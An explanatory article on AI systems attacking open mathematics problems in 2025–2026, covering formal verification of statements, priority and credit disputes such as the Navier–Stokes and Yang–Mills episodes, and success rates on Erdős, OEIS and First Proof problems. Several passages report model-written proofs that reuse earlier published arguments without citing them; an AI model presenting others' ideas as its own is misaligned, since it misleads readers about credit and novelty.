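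The remaining work is to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a formal proof of a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing. An author of the original paper and the project team then read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended conditions. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean proofs, summarises Buzzard's criteria for a headline result, which include matching a trusted statement and passing a check by an independent program.

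It is even better if the formal statement exists before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, its Lean file used the statement already in DeepMind's library, with only technical changes. People had written and reviewed that statement without knowing what the proof would look like, so OpenAI could not have tailored it to fit the proof. It covers two of the four alternatives in the Clay institute's official description of the problem, and anyone can read it to see which two.

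This kind of check depends on being able to write the question down. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from Buzzard's Xena project, says that Lean's library still lacks hundreds of definitions that modern mathematicians use. Buzzard's example in the thread on problem 124 was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Clay institute's prize problems, which says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025 the library defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. A model can write the missing definitions, but a specialist then has to check them too, because a wrong definition changes the question just as a wrong statement does.

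## Was the result new, and who deserves the credit?

Even if a proof is correct and answers the question Erdős meant, someone may have published the same result decades ago. No program can check for that. A claim to be first covers everything other people have written, so careful claimants add a condition, which readers tend to forget. Two claims made in 2025 depended on such conditions.

### Forty-eight multiplications

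In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, a computer scores them, and the models rewrite the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind called this the first improvement in 56 years on mathematician Volker Strassen's method, which takes 49.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry in the product of two 4×4 matrices, you take a row of the first and a column of the second, multiply their numbers in pairs and add the four results. Each of the 16 entries takes four multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. You can cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and apply his method to the blocks as if they were numbers. That takes seven block multiplications,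 each of which takes seven ordinary ones, or 49 in all.

This works because Strassen's method never relies on the rule that *ab* = *ba*. Numbers obey that rule, but matrices generally don't, so a method that relied on it would fail on blocks. People who only want to multiply two 4×4 matrices of numbers can use the rule, and for them 49 was never the record. In 1968, the year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on this identity:

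*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left side has two, but *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on the row and *b*₁*b*₂ only on the column, so you can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries then needs two multiplications of its own, for 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, for 16 more. The total is 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's.

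| Year | Method | Multiplications | Relies on *ab* = *ba* | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Winograd | 48 | yes | all ordinary numbers |
| 1969 | Strassen | 49 | no | all ordinary numbers |
| 1970 | Waksman | 46 | yes | all ordinary numbers |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor (DeepMind) | 47 | no | arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve (DeepMind) | 48 | no | complex numbers |

DeepMind's paper claimed an improvement on Strassen "in this setting", meaning methods that work for complex numbers without relying on *ab* = *ba*. No earlier method of this kind is known to use fewer than 49 multiplications, so the claim holds. Without the words "in this setting" it would be wrong, because complex numbers obey *ab* = *ba*, and Waksman's method, which relies on that rule, needs only 46.

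The setting is worth caring about, since anyone who wants to multiply large matrices can apply AlphaEvolve's method to blocks of blocks, as with Strassen's. The number of multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices then grows like *n*^2.792 instead of *n*^2.807. Winograd's and Waksman's methods don't allow this. (Theorists have had methods with smaller exponents since around 1980, but they pay off only for enormous matrices.)

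AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications, but the method itself contains complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method was no help for matrices of real numbers. People removed that restriction within about a month, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Others refined the 48-multiplication method the following spring, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026).

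### A bound that people had already beaten

On 20 August 2025, two months before his posts about the Erdős problems, Sébastien Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro could prove "new interesting mathematics". He had given it a paper on gradient descent, the basic method for training most AI models.

Gradient descent minimizes a function by repeatedly moving against its slope, each time by a distance equal to the slope times a fixed number called the step size. If the function is convex (roughly a bowl) and its slope changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, its value falls at every step as long as the step size is below 2/*L*. In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir asked whether each fall is also no bigger than the one before. They proved that it is for step sizes up to 1/*L* and gave a counterexample for step sizes above 1.75/*L*, leaving the range in between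 unresolved.

GPT-5 Pro proved that the answer is yes up to 1.5/*L*, and Bubeck checked the proof. But Barzilai and Shamir had already posted a revised version of their paper in the spring, with Moslem Zamani as a third author, that proved it up to 1.75/*L* and closed the gap.

In one dimension, a proof of the 1.5/*L* bound takes only a few lines. Let η be the step size, *g*₀ and *g*₁ the slopes at two successive points, and *d* = *g*₀ − *g*₁. Standard facts about such functions show that the function's decrease in one step exceeds its decrease in the next by at least η*g*₁*d* + *d*²/(2*L*), and that η*g*₀*d* is at least *d*²/*L*. Since *g*₁ = *g*₀ − *d*, the excess is at least (1.5/*L* − η)*d*², which cannot be negative if η is at most 1.5/*L*. Without the *d*²/(2*L*) term, the argument works only up to 1/*L*. A specialist could probably have improved the bound from 1/*L* to 1.5/*L* in an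 afternoon.

Bubeck mentioned the revised paper in the same thread and said the model's proof was different. He was probably right that the model hadn't copied it, because a model that had found the revised paper would presumably have given the better bound. So the argument may have been new, but what it showed about gradient descent was already available in April. His opening sentence was hype, as anyone who read the whole thread could tell.

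### Old answers to neglected questions

In the following months, models produced several correct solutions to Erdős problems that turned out to be old. One was for Problem 333. An undergraduate announced it at Christmas, and another user traced it to a 1977 paper within hours. Feng and colleagues report that DeepMind's agent had found that paper earlier in December, and the team corrected the claim.

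Problem 897 is about additive functions. If two numbers have no common factor, the value of an additive function at their product is the sum of its values at each number. After a model solved the problem, it turned out that Eduard Wirsing had covered the question in 1981, in a long paper on the growth of such functions.

Problem 1026 concerns a row of *k*² different positive numbers that add up to 1. The question is whether you can always cross out numbers so that the rest are in rising or falling order and still add up to at least 1/*k*. If the numbers are all nearly equal, this nearly follows from a theorem that Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, which guarantees that you can keep *k* of them. In December 2025 mathematicians working with AI tools proved that you always can. They then found that three other mathematicians had proved it in 2016, in a paper mainly about tournaments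 and incidence geometry.

Problem 397 concerns the number of ways to choose half of a group of objects. There are 6 ways for 4 objects, 20 for 6, 70 for 8 and 924 for 12. Write *M*(4) = 6 and so on. Erdős and others asked whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. The answer is no, and an example is

*M*(4) × *M*(12) × *M*(98) = *M*(6) × *M*(8) × *M*(100).

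You can check this with a calculator. The two small numbers on the left multiply to 5,544 and those on the right to 1,400, a ratio of 3.96. *M*(100) is also 3.96 times *M*(98), since (100 × 99)/(50 × 50) = 3.96. The same pattern gives infinitely many examples.

DeepMind's agent found a counterexample in December, and someone using GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle found one a little later. People later noticed that the problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test. Feng and colleagues could have proved from their logs that their solution came before the GPT-5.2 Pro one, but they were content to give up priority. They concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality".

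In 1947, Marshall Hall gave in passing an example that disproves the conjecture in Erdős problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it.

Human mathematicians rarely publish results that turn out to be already known. Feng and colleagues think this happens so often with AI because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. A model that tries hundreds of problems will also mostly succeed on the easiest ones, which are the most likely to have an existing answer that nobody had connected to them. The overlaps therefore come partly from how people choose which successes to announce, and are weaker evidence about the models than a list of them would suggest.

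### Borrowing without knowing it

An overlap can also mean that the model had seen the answer. Feng and colleagues checked their agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken its rediscovered solutions from the papers that contained them. But a model may have learned a solution in training, directly or through some other text, and later reproduce it without a reference, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Lean cannot detect this, because it accepts a correct proof whether or not it was copied.

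A model can borrow the main idea of an earlier solution without copying the whole thing. Kevin Barreto, who worked on four of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved around the turn of the year, stresses that the model's arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three of them, including the one for problem 728, resemble work by Carl Pomerance, who then explored the questions further. The fourth is similar in spirit to a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the problem's discussion page.

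In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a model it was still developing. The company's announcement said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Two mathematicians disputed this, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One of the results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI presented this argument as the model's own. The other result answers a well-known question about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had wondered whether every group has a certain kind of approximation by simpler groups, and the paper constructs one that doesn't. Francesco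 Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned by the result until he read the paper closely and found that its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI corrected the sentence about the lack of progress. It also said that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper. The original sentence was hype, because the proof draws on two recent papers that are progress. The magazine's headline also went too far. Only Miller spoke of misconduct, and he thought the omissions were deliberate, but nothing the magazine reported shows intent. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas and blamed "the big PR machine".

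Earlier authors don't always feel deprived of credit. Another OpenAI proof concerns how much harder it gets to win a game when players who share entangled particles must play many copies at once. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was "gratified" that the proof begins where a paper of his stopped and gets past the limits of his method. He suspected that specialists in neighbouring fields already know the tricks it uses. But he felt the proof lacked an explanation of why anyone would think of trying them, which an author would normally supply and readers need in order to use the idea elsewhere.

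### How to divide the credit

Credit for a result like this could go to several parties. The model may have found the argument, but someone chose the problem, ran the model and checked the answer. Other people built the model, and others had published the ideas it used.

Companies and the people who use their models don't always agree on how to share their part of the credit. After the unit distance proof, a blogger named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked its work. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Bubeck objected, saying the result was an achievement of the whole company and people shouldn't single out those "at the end of the funnel". The blog's author agreed with him in that case.

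Most publishers don't accept an AI tool as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Feng and colleagues go further and think people should always write the paper, even when a model's text is correct, because someone has to answer for the attributions. But Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that some mathematicians would sometimes name a system as author if it had produced a valid proof.

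The people who pose the problems also have a claim to credit. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, collected 29 open problems that ask for a simple rule to explain a family of polynomials. For each one they wrote code for the objects involved, computed the data that a rule would have to match, and built a checker to reject rules that fit the data without explaining it. OpenAI's researchers then ran the company's internal models on the problems and obtained proposed solutions to several. Mathematicians once took eight years to find such a rule. A model that found a new one would deserve a large share of the credit, but it would have had nothing to work on without the months of preparation.

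Mathematicians can usually settle these questions for a single result by reading it. It is harder to say anything general, but Tao tried in January 2026. He looked over the Erdős problems that people had solved with some help from AI and saw a trade-off between how much the AI had done and how difficult or novel the solution was. He described four kinds of solution:

| What the AI did | What the solutions were like |
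|---|---|
| everything | short, mostly standard techniques, often with a very similar result already in print |
| modified an existing solution | a partial answer made complete, or a better constant |
| proved key steps in a long exchange with people | moderately complicated and new |
| side jobs such as code, pictures and references | difficult research papers |

The pattern fitted the evidence of that winter, but by May it no longer held for the difficulty of the problems. After what Scientific American called "a straightforward query", OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem that leading number theorists had tried and failed to solve.

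Tao's trade-off has held up better for novelty. The August results were hard and owed much to recent papers, but the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof disagreed about how original it was, so the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's "human + AI" label also gives the trade-off some support, since the problems that earn it are presumably harder than those a model can solve unaided. Tao was describing only the solutions he had seen by January 2026.

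### Navier–Stokes: who was first, and at what

The largest dispute began in September 2026. The Clay institute's prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Under C and D, a blowup can happen in those two spaces if a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid.

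Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how two Spanish mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, opened the route through C and D. While most researchers were looking for blowups with computer simulations, they stacked infinitely many "layers", each a harmless flow with a smooth force, into one flow that blows up. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the combined force was no longer smooth, so the method fell short of the prize.

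Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's models. Their collaboration was a private one, according to Buckmaster, with no involvement by either employer. The results came in this order:

| Result | Who | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, rough outside force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | by 2023 | by 2023 |
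| Euler, smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 15 August 2026 | 7 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | OpenAI | 5 September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | | 20 November |

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, with different groups of agents working on different versions of each. About 100 agents produced a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. Bubeck put the computing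 cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

The rumour was wrong, so OpenAI was racing to match a result that nobody had. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and had an unchecked proof for an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of the contacts between the two sides. He says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September that he and Alpöge had work in this area and would soon post it. He says the reply included a request for details, so that the two sides could avoid competing, and an offer of computing power. In OpenAI's account, the contacts began after its proof was complete, on 6 September. If Buckmaster's dates are right, he told OpenAI about the coming paper while its agents were still working.

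On 6 September Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and a colleague. He says they first told him that the model had simply been given the problem, but that it came out during the call that a whole team had worked on it, starting with easier problems. OpenAI's published account now agrees with him on those points. He says they proposed that either OpenAI would publish a day after him, or he alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and credit the model, leaving Alpöge off the paper. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he was asked that question when he refused and said he would go public. OpenAI says it offered to release the results together, to recognise the pair's priority, and to show them its prompts and later the proof.

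Alpöge was not on the calls. According to Buckmaster, Alpöge had received tips that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, and he turned down a proposal to talk to Bubeck one to one, saying that conversations should go through Buckmaster. The pair published their papers in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

The most serious question is whether the model learned from the work of Buckmaster's group, which had put its drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, but he stresses that he doesn't know and is accusing nobody. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It also wrote that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped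 to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Live Science reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The pair's breakthrough came on 15 August, so if that is true, the model can't have learned it from their prompts.

Buckmaster found the choice of a smooth outside force suspicious because hardly anyone was working on it. The choice could have an innocent explanation, since the Clay institute's description lists that case, OpenAI says it assigned groups to all four statements, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Nobody outside the company can check the logs, so readers have to decide how far to trust its word. The inability to check is also a practical problem for anyone with an unpublished idea, and Mills (2026), in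 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asks whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools. The story's summary line, "The company denies any ties to other research", is too strong, because OpenAI said openly that a rumour about the other research had started its effort.

Both sides accept that the earlier authors deserve much of the credit. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa should get a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that OpenAI's paper cites them. It added that the paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, which is more modest than most headlines.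 Córdoba told Scientific American that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock". Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

OpenAI's proof satisfies the prize rules on what to prove, though the company says it won't claim the prize. But statements A and C can both be true, since a fluid might blow up only when an outside force acts on it. Whether a fluid can blow up without one stayed open for ten more weeks, until 20 November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). OpenAI has priority for the prize problem as the institute worded it, and Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for the version without an outside force.

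### Yang–Mills: a theorem with missing references

In late October OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954 (4gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and physicists now use such theories to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists calculate with these theories very successfully, but nobody had shown that the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Showing this is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

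OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians before releasing it in full. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, and its members included Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the Clay institute's description of the problem. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had built was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but did not name the earlier authors.

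A missing reference takes longer to fix than a weak formal statement, because the committee has to work out who had which idea, and those people may not have seen the proof. Many of them couldn't have seen it that month, because the committee was withholding OpenAI's material while it checked correctness and attribution.

That decision drew a lot of criticism. The committee defended a short, fixed delay so that readers would get a result together with an explanation of what it establishes. But it conceded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and called for physicists to discuss the matter openly. Until they have, the committee will release what it receives without delay. On 25 November it posted all the remaining OpenAI material, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

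## How often do the models fail?

Models fail far more often than they succeed, but hardly anyone except the people who ran them hears about the failures. Mathematicians argue over credit only when a model has solved something.

In a post of 17 January, Tao (2026) explained why the failures stay hidden. Someone who fails to solve an open problem with a model has little reason to report it, and such reports are less likely to spread. The public therefore sees a sample heavily skewed toward successes, even if every announcement is honest. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

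### One percent of 600 problems

Suppose five teams each give the same 600 open problems to their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem. Together the teams can expect about 30 solutions and 2,970 failures. If they announce the solutions as they come over six months, the public hears about more than one a week. Someone who saw only the announcements could easily think that the models solve most of what people give them.

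A much worse model could also make the news. If it had a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, a single team would still have a 45% chance of solving at least one of its 600 problems (1 − 0.999^600), and the five teams would have a 95% chance of at least one solution between them.

Real problems are not equally hard. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts at difficult Erdős problems, it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It made 172 attempts at 56 others and solved none. So an average success rate of 1% probably means that the model nearly always solves a few problems and almost never solves a great many others. Five teams with similar models would mostly solve the same problems, and their 30 announcements would contain far fewer than 30 new results. But each new model and each new list of problems brings more new results.

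One announced success does show that the model can solve that problem, with some unknown amount of computing and help. If the problem is famous, the success is strong evidence of ability, because many capable people have failed at it, and hidden failures on other problems don't change that. But it is weak evidence about how the model would do on the next problem. In the example, a model with a 1% success rate and a model with a 20% rate would both be almost certain to solve at least one of the 600, so a reader can't tell which one a company has from the news that its model solved "an open problem". If the company had named a single problem beforehand, a success would be 20 times as likely with the better model.

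### Counting the failures

Tao's post recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had started with Mehmet Mars Seven to record failures as well as successes. The site collects attempts by leading models at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Most of the early attempts were by GPT-5.2 Pro. "Solved" on the site means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers can then label the attempt, for example as "incorrect", "known" (it reproduces an existing result), "technicality" (it answers the wording but not the intended problem) or "accepted".

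Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent, or roughly six to twelve of the 600 or so then open. He added that the successes were overwhelmingly at the easy end and that the typical Erdős problem was not yet within reach. In December, DeepMind got 13 correct answers out of 700, a similar rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported both the low success rate and the new solution, to problem 281, in its headline.

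In May 2026, DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%). These were all the Erdős statements in DeepMind's Lean library at the time, so nobody chose the problems to suit the agent. The agent keeps a collection of draft Lean proofs, most of which have gaps. Copies of a Gemini model revise the drafts using Lean's error messages, and they can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof. Another model ranks the drafts so that the agent spends more time on the promising ones. The agent stops when a draft has no gaps left.

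DeepMind also tried AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public reference work on sequences such as the primes. It had asked Gemini to pick them from 2,649 open conjectures, choosing ones that were interesting but not famous and that looked suitable for automated proof. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of the 492, or 9%.

That figure was surpassed about three months later. In August, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested ordinary commercial models on the same 492 conjectures, with a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. Some of the improvement must come from using a newer model, since Opus 4.8 came out three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random 100. Each tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points,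 so success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

Adamczewski thinks most of these conjectures had received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and nearly half of the conjectures concern sequences for which the encyclopedia lists no links or references. Adamczewski did not recheck the Lean statements and thinks some are probably misformalised, which tends to make them easier, so the true success rate may be a little lower.

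The FrontierMath Erdős problems are at the other extreme. In September, five models each tried the 68 problems once, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four, including Claude Fable 5, settled none.

GPT-6 Astra's most striking result, a disproof for problem 1, did not count towards its score because the attempt went over the $300 limit. The problem, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of a set of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be. The attempt cost $405 because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the stand-in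 prices Epoch AI used were too low to stop it at $300. Adamczewski and Bloom left the score at 2 of 68 and reported the disproof separately, along with further attempts that brought the total to five problems for more than $220,000.

### First Proof, round one

*First Proof* (2026) describes an experiment with the kind of question that comes up in a mathematician's daily work, which is not much like either a neglected conjecture or a famous one. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research. They had already solved these problems but had not published the answers, so every problem was certain to have a solution and a model could not look it up.

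The organisers put the problems online in February 2026 and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. The technology site The Sociable reported that in the organisers' own tests, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two problems had a proof that held up.

OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training and released its proofs on 14 February. It first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew that claim and listed five other proofs as very likely correct, so OpenAI's count seems to have fallen from six to five. The company published all ten attempts, including the failures, which makes this a much better announcement than the one about the Erdős problems four months earlier.

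OpenAI also admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its researchers had sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that looked fruitful, and had asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. For some problems they had picked the best of a few attempts, which can greatly raise the success rate if someone can recognise the good proof. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time.

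No official grade was ever given to compare with OpenAI's five. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it could be hard to tell how much people had contributed. According to *Scientific American*, several other entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and models. The unsigned slides *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026) credit Google's Aletheia with six, based on a majority assessment by experts.

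### Rounds two and three

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to use public models and had 24 hours to work without human help. Requiring public models excluded internal ones, so the round could not test the companies' strongest claims. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three university teams entered harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. Thirty experts graded 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them.

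At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. In April, the problem authors had tried weaker public models, which solved none of the ten, so the set contained few easy problems. A pass meant that the mathematics was right or needed only small repairs, not that the solution gave proper credit. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, and two of them did not cite him.

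How hard a problem was for people did not reliably predict how hard it was for the models. One system found a new way to solve problem 5, which had taken a team of three experts four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks, using a third of his working time. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thought that the unsolved problems might simply be further from published work, according to 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese summary of Nature's report.

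The press was harsher about these results than the evidence justified. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* graded a system that had got six or seven research problems basically right. Nature wrote that the models had not lived up to the skills of top mathematicians. But no mathematician took the test, and it is doubtful that anyone could have solved seven problems from such different fields in a day. The mathematicians who wrote problem 6 had spent four to five months on it.

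First Proof (2026) published the newest results, from the third round, on 14 October. This time a wrong proof could earn a negative score, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a bad one. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which lists the results for all five systems.

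| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (university team) | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were right. Every proof that Humanize submitted had major errors. Both did badly, but a mathematician working with Siege would have had only two bad proofs to read. MerLean did worse than the model it was built on. ProofCouncil did better than its underlying model, but it cost $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

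First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This may reflect real progress, especially since the known proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in June and five in February, but it could also be luck, because there were only ten problems. A system with a steady 60% chance of solving each problem would score between four and eight about nine times in ten, so chance could explain a rise from five to seven, though not the gap between nine and zero.

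First Proof takes donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. Unlike the early FrontierMath, it disclosed this from the start of the graded rounds. It also publishes the proofs, referees' reports and logs, so outsiders can check the grading.

### Why the rates don't compare

These tests produced success rates from 0% to 90%, and most of the difference comes from the problems.

| Problems | Model | Date (2026) | Solved |
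|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems on Bloom's list | mostly GPT-5.2 Pro | January | 1–2% |
| Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | May | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | May | 44 of 492 (9%) |
| the same conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | August | 147 of 492 (30%) |
| a random 100 of them | Claude Fable 5 | August | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| hard Erdős conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | September | 0 of 68 (0%) |
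| the same conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | September | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| First Proof, round three | GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the sequence conjectures but none of the hard Erdős conjectures, though it had a bigger budget for the Erdős ones. GPT-6 Astra went from 3% to 70% within weeks. The First Proof problems all had proofs of at most 12 pages, while nobody knew whether anyone could find proofs of the Erdős conjectures.

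Similar success rates can also hide large differences. The 1–2% in January came mostly from the easiest problems on a long list, while the 3% in September came from a test without the easy problems. Comparing the two rates directly would therefore make it look as though very little had changed in between.

The rates also leave out partial progress. Erdős problem 539 concerns how fast a certain quantity grows, and published bounds had placed the exponent between 1/2 and 2/3. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system determined the exponent. The exact rate of growth is still unknown, so the problem counts as unsolved.

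### When a low rate is good enough

A success rate of 1% may be good enough for a model working on open problems, provided that attempts are cheap. Tao made this point in the same post, writing that with over 600 problems to try, even such a rate led to "an impressively large" set of contributions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried.

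Cost figures, like success rates, can leave out failures. Adamczewski reports that Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it settled. Its failures typically ran to the $50 limit. If all 345 did, they cost about $17,000 in total, and including them raises the cost per solution to about $130. OpenAI wrote in August that finding its ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), as quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. That figure presumably leaves out any problems the model failed to solve.

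The cost per solution is low even when failures are included. For the 68 hard Erdős conjectures, it was about $10,000. Bloom had chosen each conjecture because a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Further attempts brought diminishing returns, raising the total from two solutions to five and the overall cost to about $44,000 per solution.

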